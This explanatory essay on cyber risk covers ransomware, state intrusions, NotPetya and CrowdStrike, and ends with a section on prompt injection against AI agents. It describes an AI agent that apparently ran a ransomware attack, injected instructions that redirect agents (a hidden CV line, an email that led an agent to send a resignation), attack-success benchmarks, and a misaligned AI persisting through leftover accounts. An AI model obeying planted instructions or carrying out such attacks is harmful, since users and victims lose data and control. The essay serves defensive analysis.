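Ransomware victims have become less willing to pay. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that gangs received about $1.25 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, the latest full year, even though the number of victims they claimed rose by about half in 2025. Chainalysis can count only the wallets it has identified and often revises its totals upwards, so the small fall in 2025 may disappear. The fall in the payment rate is much larger and harder to dismiss. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs for their victims, found that only 23 per cent of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85 per cent in early 2019.

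Better backups or distrust of gangs could explain this pattern. The pattern makes extortion less profitable, which should eventually discourage it. For now, gangs seem to be making up some of the lost income by attacking more victims.

### The extortion that nobody could settle

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack in which paying the ransom could not have restored the data. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls it the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a large language model. According to Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, an AI agent broke into a server and moved on to a company's production database, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding bitcoin. The agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored it or sent it anywhere.

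In the formula above, p was zero, so the victim should have paid nothing. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) compares ordinary ransomware to a burglar who changes the lock and keeps a spare key, but here there was no spare key. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI and the law* that a cyber policy's usual remedy, paying to restore access, could not work. The loss fell instead under the cover for lost data and interrupted business. The agent then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

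The evidence that an AI did the work is fairly good. The attacker's code included plain-language notes explaining why it chose each target, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. After one failed login, the attacker took 31 seconds to produce a fifteen-line correction that addressed the cause of the failure. Clark counted more than 600 separate, purposeful pieces of code in a short period.

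It is less clear how independent the agent was. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). Nobody knows where the agent got the database password, though it did not appear to come from the victim's systems. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in programmers' documentation, but it is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, so he cannot tell whether the model drew the address from its training data or the criminal supplied it. For the same reason, the displayed key could in principle survive in the criminal's logs, although Clark treats it as lost.

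Outsiders can verify little about the case. Sysdig has not named the victim, and in October Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) still described the case as resting on a single vendor's report. Clark mentions text planted on a target, which suggests that the first server was a decoy Sysdig was watching. The database was on a separate machine. Whether the case was a first also depends on the definition. According to the Ukrainian site inshe.tv, Google reported in November that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found flaws and wrote exploits without human help, and it also presented this as a first.

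The key was more likely lost by mistake than because an AI attacker did not care about being paid. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, says in Scholes's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that the human operator looked like an amateur who let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. Clark's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026) reports that later in July the same contact address appeared in a new program, which locks each file in the conventional way, so that whoever holds the matching private key can unlock it. The criminal apparently wanted a working business and had got the first attempt wrong.

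Even so, the attacker's wish to be paid did not protect the victim. Holding back as DarkSide did takes skill as well as greed, since somebody has to keep the keys and answer the emails. AI agents let people run an extortion without having learned how, and some of those people will destroy data they meant to sell back. The new program also targets files that are harder to replace, including trained AI models, which Clark estimates cost between $75,000 and $500,000 each to rebuild. If more victims lose their data after paying, p will fall for every gang. That should reduce payments, but it also weakens each gang's incentive to behave well.

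### Volt Typhoon

Extortionists hold back for money, but some states have broken into infrastructure and done nothing visible with the access. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state, which it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into networks in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with agencies from allied countries, reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept its access to some of those networks for at least five years.

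The agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself for "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. They inferred this from its interest in the equipment that controls physical machinery and from its choice of targets, such as water utilities, which have little to offer spies. Nobody has publicly reported that the group damaged anything. China denies involvement and has accused the United States of inventing the story. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission, connected to American support for Taiwan.

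The usual explanation for the inaction is deterrence. An attack is worth making when B > q × C, where B is the attacker's gain, q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and responds, and C is the harm that response would do to the attacker. China would gain very little from a peacetime blackout in Ohio. The United States has said since 2011 that it may answer a serious cyberattack with military force, so C could be enormous.

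The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that retaliation is only one of several things that discourage cyberattacks. Good defences lower the expected gain, norms can make an attack embarrassing, and economic ties mean that an attacker also hurts itself. China sold the United States more than $400 billion of goods in 2024, so it has a reason to avoid damaging the American economy, much as a racketeer needs the shop he extorts to stay open.

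Deterrence is hard to confirm, because a state that is afraid to attack behaves the same way as one that never wanted to or one that is waiting for the right time. Access like Volt Typhoon's loses most of its value once an attacker uses it, since defenders find the intruder and close the hole. A planner who expects a war over Taiwan would therefore leave it unused until the war started.

### Whether cyberattacks are worth much in a war

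Thomas Rid, a political scientist now at Johns Hopkins University, gave a different reason for calm in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), a paper he later expanded into a book. Following the nineteenth-century war theorist Clausewitz, he held that an act of war must be potentially violent, a means to an end, and political. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. Past attacks had been sabotage, espionage or subversion, and he thought computers often made these less violent, because a saboteur can break a machine without endangering the people beside it. He also argued that a cyberattack able to do serious physical damage usually has to be built for one particular target, which makes it expensive and hard to reuse.

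On this view, states hold back partly because they have little to gain. The war in Ukraine offers some support. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainians, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. Since 2022 Russian missiles and drones have done far more harm to the same grid. A cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat disrupted communications on the first day of the invasion, but it mainly supported a conventional assault.

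Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who wrote *Cybersecurity and AI* for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, takes less comfort from the record. He thinks much infrastructure is easy to break into and has escaped worse attacks mainly because of "the reticence of potential attackers". He calls the gap between what attackers could do and what they have done a "cyberattack overhang", and worries that AI will give the same abilities to groups with less to lose.

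Under the deterrence formula, restraint could also end quickly. Once two countries are at war, they already face sanctions and missiles, so a cyberattack adds little to the punishment. At the same time B rises, because delaying troop ships by two days may now matter a great deal. A state could hold back for ten years and then attack within an hour, using the same reasoning throughout. Years without a destructive attack are therefore good evidence about how states behave in peacetime but poor evidence about how they would behave in a crisis, which is what the American agencies say Volt Typhoon is preparing for.

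Rid's argument still applies in a crisis, because weak attacks do not become powerful when states are more willing to use them. But it depends partly on how much labour a destructive attack requires, which may change.

### The freezer attacks of 2026

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, is a partial test of attackers' restraint. In its first week, experts told AFP that spectacular successes against well-protected systems were unlikely because attackers prefer weaker targets (*Iran hacking capability still a threat despite war damage*, 2026). The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* lists later hacks, including those of the Los Angeles transit system, American water treatment plants and ships bound for the United States.

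In the early hours of 12 October, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigeration systems across France. According to Gulf News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*, temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and the Intermarché chain alone reported losses of "tens of millions of euros". Martin (2026) reported in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that French investigators counted about 700 affected sites and at least 15 fires. On 9 November France formally blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, citing traces of Farsi, the attackers' servers and similarities to the unit's earlier work. Iran denies any role.

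If France is right, this attacker's motive was the opposite of a racketeer's. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The Irish Times (*The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks*, 2026) that the aim was "sowing panic in Europe". France was attacked although it had largely stayed out of the war. Punishment had not prevented the attack either. The United States had sanctioned two of the three men in 2024 and had offered up to $10 million for information about them. France has now asked for international arrest warrants, which will have little effect while the men remain in Iran.

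The harm was still limited. The attack affected about 7 per cent of France's 10,000 supermarkets, and shoppers could go to another shop. The hackers attacked several small hydroelectric plants at the same time, with what ANSSI called "moderate effects" (MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026)). Perhaps Iran avoided anything bad enough to bring France into the war. The limited effects on the hydroelectric plants suggest that it also could not easily do more, which is closer to Rid's explanation. The two reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, but the difference matters because better tools would remove only the second.

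Some evidence suggests that attackers' tools are improving. Omri Segev Moyal, whose Israeli firm Profero investigated an attack on a food plant in May, told KJZZ for *A new cold war* (2026) that the intruders tried settings faster than any person could until they destroyed the freezer compressors. He attributes part of this to AI. The plant stopped work for more than a week while it waited for parts.

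Attackers can also set limits within an attack. In December 2023 a group called Predatory Sparrow, which Iran links to Israel, disabled more than half of Iran's petrol stations. The group said it had acted "in a controlled manner" and had warned the emergency services beforehand, according to TechRadar's *Iranian petrol stations targeted in controlled cyberattack*. Nobody has independently confirmed the warnings, but many stations could still sell fuel manually.

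A government can't punish an attacker it hasn't identified, and France needed four weeks to name a culprit. By then a second wave had spoiled food in at least ten other European countries and reached three French blood service sites, where staff had to move blood to other cold stores. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told The Irish Times that the targets looked more like Russia's usual ones, and that another state might have hired the Iranian unit. By late November no government had publicly blamed anyone for the second wave.

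## NotPetya: a worm that spread worldwide, and the recovery

When attackers do not hold back, the harm depends on how many organisations they can disable at once and how quickly those organisations recover. The hardest test so far of these two limits came on 27 June 2017, when a worm later named NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history".

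### A tax program and a false ransom note

Most companies operating in Ukraine filed their taxes with M.E.Doc, a program made by a small local firm. About a million businesses used it, according to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary's *NotPetya* (2021), a Columbia University case study. Attackers broke into the firm, reportedly using an employee's stolen password and a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid a backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates, which customers installed as routine maintenance.

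Once inside a network, the worm copied itself from computer to computer on its own. It exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had already patched on newer systems, using code that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency. It also collected login details from each machine it took over and tried them on others, so one unpatched computer could let it spread through a network of patched ones.

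NotPetya encrypted each machine and displayed a demand for payment. The demand was a disguise, because the attackers could not restore the data, and Steinberg and colleagues conclude that they only wanted to destroy it. Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, said at a 2025 conference that Microsoft had broken the encryption but would have had to unlock every device separately, which was too slow to be useful (Infosecurity Magazine, *#Infosec2025*, 2025).

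Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of them of developing parts of the worm (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive*, 2020). The charges are unproven, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. The likely motive was to hurt Ukraine and frighten off foreign companies that did business there. But the worm also infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-owned energy companies, which suggests that its makers could not fully control where it spread.

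The usual estimate of the damage is $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this figure to a White House assessment, although the White House publicly said only "billions". CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives $10 billion as the upper end of the estimates. Four large victims account for about $1.7 billion: the drug maker Merck ($870 million), FedEx ($400 million), the shipping company Maersk ($250–300 million) and the snack maker Mondelez (nearly $190 million). Merck and Mondelez then had to fight insurers who called the attack an act of war.

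Maersk's chief executive told investors that the worm had attacked about 7,000 companies. For the total to reach $10 billion, the others would have had to lose a little over $1 million each on average. That is possible but looks high, since most victims were in Ukraine, where companies are smaller. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was there, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If ESET meant money and the $10 billion is right, Ukraine lost about $8 billion, or roughly 7 per cent of its annual output. More probably, ESET was counting infected machines or the $10 billion is too high.

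Some of the harm was not financial. Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania with two hospitals, lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week.

### Why the worm stopped

NotPetya stopped spreading because it ran out of computers to infect, not because a defender shut it down. MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017) explained why at the time. Machines infected by WannaCry, a worm that had used the same stolen exploit a month earlier, searched the whole internet for more targets, while those infected by NotPetya searched only the local network. Local networks are limited in size, so NotPetya soon reached every machine it could.

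A simple model shows how much this mattered. Suppose that the poisoned update starts the worm in n organisations, and that each infected organisation passes it to r others on average. The total number infected is

n × (1 + r + r² + …) = n / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If the update reaches 6,000 organisations and each infected organisation infects an average of r others, the total is about 6,700 when r is 0.1 and 60,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the worm spreads until it runs out of vulnerable organisations. For NotPetya r was close to zero, because the worm could cross from one company to another only where their networks were joined. For WannaCry it was well above 1 until a researcher found a check in the code that let him switch the worm off.

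Early counts fit this explanation. eWEEK reported that by the morning after the attack, the security firm Symantec had detected fewer than 150 affected organisations in Ukraine and fewer than 50 in the United States. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000 infected machines, over 70 per cent of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Microsoft's count is almost certainly too low, since Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs, and computers the worm had disabled probably could not report to Microsoft.

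So the limit called independence did hold, but because of how the attackers had written the worm. If it had searched the internet for targets, as WannaCry did, it would have reached many more victims, though not everyone. Passwords stolen from one company rarely work on another company's computers, and the exploit would have failed on patched machines.

The boundary between networks also did not protect offices on the same network. A multinational's "local" network can span the world, and Maersk's did. Its IT staff had warned about outdated systems and had planned and budgeted for a redesign that would have divided the network into segments. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the company never carried it out, partly because the work did not count towards the IT executives' bonuses.

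### How Maersk recovered

Maersk carries close to a fifth of the world's shipping containers. The worm got in through a computer in its Odessa office that ran M.E.Doc, and within minutes it was disabling machines on several continents. Banks ordered staff to shut down the whole network. He says this took six to eight hours, while Steinberg and colleagues say disconnecting it took about two. When a team checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. The company's internet-based phones were also down, and Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on paper.

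Maersk's worst loss was its directory, the central record of a Windows network's users, its computers and what each user may open. About 150 servers called domain controllers held copies of it, and any one that failed could restore itself from the others. Nobody had planned for all of them failing together. Backups of most other servers survived because the worm did not infect the mainframes, the storage system or the machines running Linux, a different operating system. But the index to those backups was on an infected server, and without the directory, staff had no easy way to get at the company's data.

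Staff called offices around the world and found one intact domain controller in West Africa, where a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. Banks places it in Lagos, Nigeria. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana. They say the internet connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to England. Since the drive was in Nigeria in both accounts, the disagreement may come from someone mistaking a stop on its journey for the start.

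Maersk decided to wipe and rebuild its computers rather than clean them. It brought in Deloitte and IBM, which according to Banks supplied 10,000 people between them, and borrowed engineers from companies that had escaped the worm. Sales staff learned to set up PCs so that technicians could do harder work. Maersk planned to send out the new software on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Instead, Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied them onto sticks.

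Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he said would normally take six months (ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Steinberg and colleagues say the full recovery took nearly two months, while Banks says it took three months. Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18* (2018) reported a loss of $250–300 million in profit, while Banks put the cost of the attack and the recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

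Meanwhile, 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals had stopped loading and unloading. Trucks queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep food from spoiling. The chief executive said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

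Ships at sea sailed normally. On land, employees took bookings through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts, and tracked containers with paper records and Post-it notes. According to Ti Insight, Snabe said shipping volume fell by only 20 per cent and staff handled the rest manually. This is the company's own figure and does not cover the costs to others. The head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers alone had lost tens of millions of dollars that nobody repaid.

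### The CrowdStrike outage

Seven years later, a much larger number of computers failed at the same time, though nobody had attacked them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company whose software watches business computers for signs of intruders, sent out a faulty update. It made Windows computers crash, and crash again whenever they restarted. Insurance Journal reported that airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off air, and some people could not use banking or health services.

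Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Microsoft, as quoted by GeekWire, said the disruption was so large because many companies that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not download the fix. Administrators had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand unless they found a way to automate it, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help (TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). Some administrators first needed a recovery key to unlock the disk, but the keys were on servers that had also crashed. Maersk had made much the same mistake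 by keeping the index to its backups on a machine that could fail with everything else.

CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 29 July. In ten days, thousands of organisations repaired nearly 200 times as many computers as Maersk had rebuilt in the same time. They could do this because the data was still there and each machine needed only a few minutes of work. Parametrix, which insures against outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

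CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. If it had started with 1 per cent of machines and waited an hour, the accident would have disabled about 85,000 computers. Staged releases can catch a faulty update because it fails immediately and visibly, but they are much weaker protection against an attacker. The people behind NotPetya put a backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates weeks before they used it, so the software would have seemed to work normally in an early test.

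### Software monoculture

Both incidents disabled many organisations because those organisations ran the same software. Seven security specialists, including Dan Geer, then chief technology officer of the consultancy @stake, had warned about this in September 2003. In *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), they argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They wanted society to depend less on one operating system, so that nobody could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow" (quoted from the report in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003).

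Suppose that 1,000 hospitals all use one supplier, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. The average loss is only 10 hospitals a year, but all 1,000 would be lost at once. If the hospitals split equally between two suppliers that fail independently, the average is still 10, but the chance of losing exactly half of them is about 2 per cent and the chance of losing all of them falls to 1 in 10,000. Using two suppliers therefore makes failures more frequent but smaller. This is better if the harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected, as it does when patients can no longer go to another hospital nearby. It is worse if every hospital needs both suppliers to function, because either failure then stops them all.

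Geer lost his job at @stake after the report came out. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) repeated his case in ecological terms, arguing that farmers who insist on monocultures have to put in ever more energy and fertiliser. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied in the same journal that true monocultures are hard to find in practice. He had a point, since computers with the same operating system can differ in their versions, settings and other programs. Microsoft's engineers then conceded part of Geer's argument. In 2006 the company announced that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code, so that an exploit that worked on one computer would often fail on the next. Geer told CIO Insight that he felt "total vindication", though he thought the underlying risk had not changed (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

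The computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider defended monoculture in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that administrators make fewer mistakes when they have only one kind of system to configure, so they recommended a uniform system with the arrangement of its code automatically scrambled on each computer. This works well against worms that rely on an exploit. It does not help when a trusted supplier sends every customer the same harmful update, because computers install it like any other update, however their code is arranged.

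The two incidents only partly support Geer. NotPetya ran only on Windows, and Maersk recovered its data partly because its backups were on other systems, which is the protection he recommended. But CrowdStrike's software ran on fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines and still stopped airlines in several countries, so a supplier can be dangerous without being a monopoly if it is popular among organisations that many others depend on.

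In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024), Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan blamed the market for the outage. Spare capacity and second suppliers cost money every year, so companies that do without them are more profitable until something fails. Schneier and Raghavan proposed that companies deliberately break parts of their own systems, as Netflix does, to check that the rest keeps working.

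### How much of the recovery was luck

Maersk needed an intact copy of its directory, and it had one only because of a power cut. Maersk would probably have recovered without this luck, but Banks estimates that the copy saved as much as four weeks. Other companies can get the same protection by keeping a copy disconnected from the network. Semperis, which sells directory recovery software, quotes Andy Powell, who later ran Maersk's security, as saying that the nine days it took to restore the directory were not good enough and that companies should aim for 24 hours.

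Maersk's employees could also work without computers, partly because they were skilled and partly because shipping was old-fashioned. In the company's magazine, Snabe complained that the industry's processes "remain largely manual, paper-based", and described plans to digitise them. Every company that carries out such plans loses some of its ability to work by hand, unless it keeps practising. During the CrowdStrike outage, for example, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner. Delta said that its system for matching crews to flights could not catch up, and people could not do the job by hand fast enough.

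Maersk could get outside help because Microsoft, IBM, Deloitte, WhatsApp and Gmail were all still working, and Maersk had no control over that. Other companies were already seeking help too. When Banks rang Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella told him it was not the first such call of the day. If 100 companies of Maersk's size had each needed 10,000 people, they would have needed a million in total, more than Deloitte and IBM employed between them. A recovery that succeeds for one company could therefore fail if a hundred needed help at once, even if each had prepared just as well.

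The attackers seem to have left Maersk alone during the repair, but they may have tried to strike again elsewhere. Ukrainian police seized the servers of M.E.Doc's maker on 4 July 2017, and the interior minister said this had stopped a second attack. Rebuilding from clean software gave Maersk some protection against anything the worm had left on its computers. The directory was more vulnerable, because restoring an old copy brings back every account in it, including any that an intruder had created beforehand. An attacker who wanted to stay, as a misaligned AI might, could have used such an account to return to the rebuilt network.

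## Prompt injection: an AI flaw with no complete fix

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page, an email or a job application. The system may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. Nobody has a complete patch for this weakness, whereas Microsoft had already patched a vulnerability that NotPetya partly relied on. Companies already live with prompt injection much as they live with break-ins. AI agents have also acted against their instructions with no outsider involved, but that is a separate problem.

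### Why the older fix does not work

Injection attacks are much older than language models. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Early sites built each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so typing a piece of SQL into a search box could make the database return everyone's records. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to look up and never runs it.

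A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It takes in one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all sit in that sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may do so. Developers can label outside text as data, train models to give it less weight, or scan it for suspicious content. These measures help, but David C points out that they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that is not built into the technology.

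Users also would not want a complete separation between instructions and data. Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text. Someone who asks an agent to register for a conference by following the steps in an email wants the agent to act on the email's instructions.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

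### Is it solvable?

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He added that an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, about its model Claude Opus 4.5, described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem".

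Results from July 2026 made this look too pessimistic. Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on 129 simulated browser tasks, with ten attempts by professional attackers at each. No attempt succeeded when the company's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution. But with only 129 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about one task in 43, at 95 per cent confidence.

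In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that prompt injection is "quite far from solved". They had cooperating AI agents search for text that would mislead a model in each of 100 tasks. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in 87 tasks when the attackers had 150 tries at each, and in 66 when they had up to 320. A cheaper Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 10 tasks, and three leading models that anyone can download did so in one each.

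The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model. They also had the attackers aim for harmless actions, such as logging a health reading while the agent was booking a tutor, so that the model would not refuse a request for looking criminal. Anthropic left its protections on and allowed attackers ten tries. With those protections off, attackers misled Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 tasks.

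The DeepMind results also show that a good score can go out of date as attackers get better tools, even if the model doesn't change. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries on about 97 per cent or more of the tasks when weaker models attacked it, but on 87 per cent when the attacker was another copy of Argon.

### Comparing the models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios a contestant had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from its user. Success rates ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers call these rates an upper bound, not an estimate of how often real attacks work, because contestants could read the agent's conversation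 beforehand and knew which action to aim for.

Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, later worked with government institutes and AI developers to build a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. When Anthropic ran it, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, the budget model, largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against attackers who adapt, though it did worse than the larger 5.5 models on the Gray Swan benchmark.

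Other tests are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average across a range of models, some of them old. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in 26.3 per cent of runs, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 per cent.

Buyers have had trouble comparing companies on prompt injection. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that Anthropic published results for four kinds of use, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Most of the favourable figures come from companies testing their own products.

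### What repeated attempts do

A low success rate can mislead, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95 per cent. If 100 people's agents read the same planted web page, that also counts as 100 attempts, so the attacker doesn't have to target one person repeatedly.

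Real attempts are often not independent. Readers can check the formula against Anthropic's July figures for Opus 5 without extra safeguards, which include both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Breached scenarios, by the formula | Breached scenarios, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
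| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

The formula overstates how widely the damage spreads, because successes cluster. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The other scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each. The formula can fit weak models better. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on one very small model were close to independent, and that the model followed planted instructions within three attempts 86 per cent of the time.

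Clustering helps a defender who can find and fix the weak spots, but it is less reassuring if the attacker can choose where to attack, because he will look for the same spots.

Repetition also exposes the attacker. David C advises organisations to log what their systems do, because failed actions may reveal somebody refining an attack. Suppose p is 1 per cent and the defender notices one failed attempt in 20 and then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds, however patient he is, falls to

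0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

This works only if the attacker has to keep targeting the same defender. If he plants text on a page that thousands of strangers' agents read, no single defender sees more than one or two failed attempts.

### Limiting what a misled agent can reach

Since some attempts will succeed, defenders also rely on restricted exposure and limit what a misled agent can do.

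Suppose an assistant can spend from an account holding $20,000, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of misleading it. The expected loss is $200. Training that makes the assistant ten times harder to mislead cuts this to $20. Without that training, a $50 spending cap cuts it to 50 cents. Ordinary code enforces the cap, so it holds however clever the attacker is. The cap has to cover total spending, or the attacker can have the assistant make 400 payments of $50.

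David C recommends a principle that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. While a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more power than that person would have. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore not have tools that its owner would refuse to give a stranger. Willison's own rule, meant to prevent data theft, is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with only the first two can still misread a document, but it cannot send the contents to a thief.

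OpenAI similarly advises users to leave the agent logged out of websites where possible, to check its requests for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email, and to give it narrow tasks.

Protections outside the model can do more than training the model itself. Against the browser attacks, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5 per cent of attempts on its own. With a scanner checking incoming text and a second program blocking dangerous actions, it failed in 0.08 per cent, about 400 times less often. Moving to Opus 5 without those protections cut the rate only about ninefold. But both programs also have to judge what looks suspicious, so a skilled attacker may learn to fool them too. David C therefore trusts fixed rules more.

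These restrictions make agents less useful. An agent that sorts an inbox, looks things up and replies needs all three of the abilities that Willison wants to keep apart. OpenAI warns against telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, which is roughly what many people want from an assistant. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich have measured part of this loss in usefulness. Their system, CaMeL, plans its actions from the user's request alone and uses ordinary code to control where outside data can go. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. That is a modest loss for a company handling payroll, but the test contained only tasks specified in advance.

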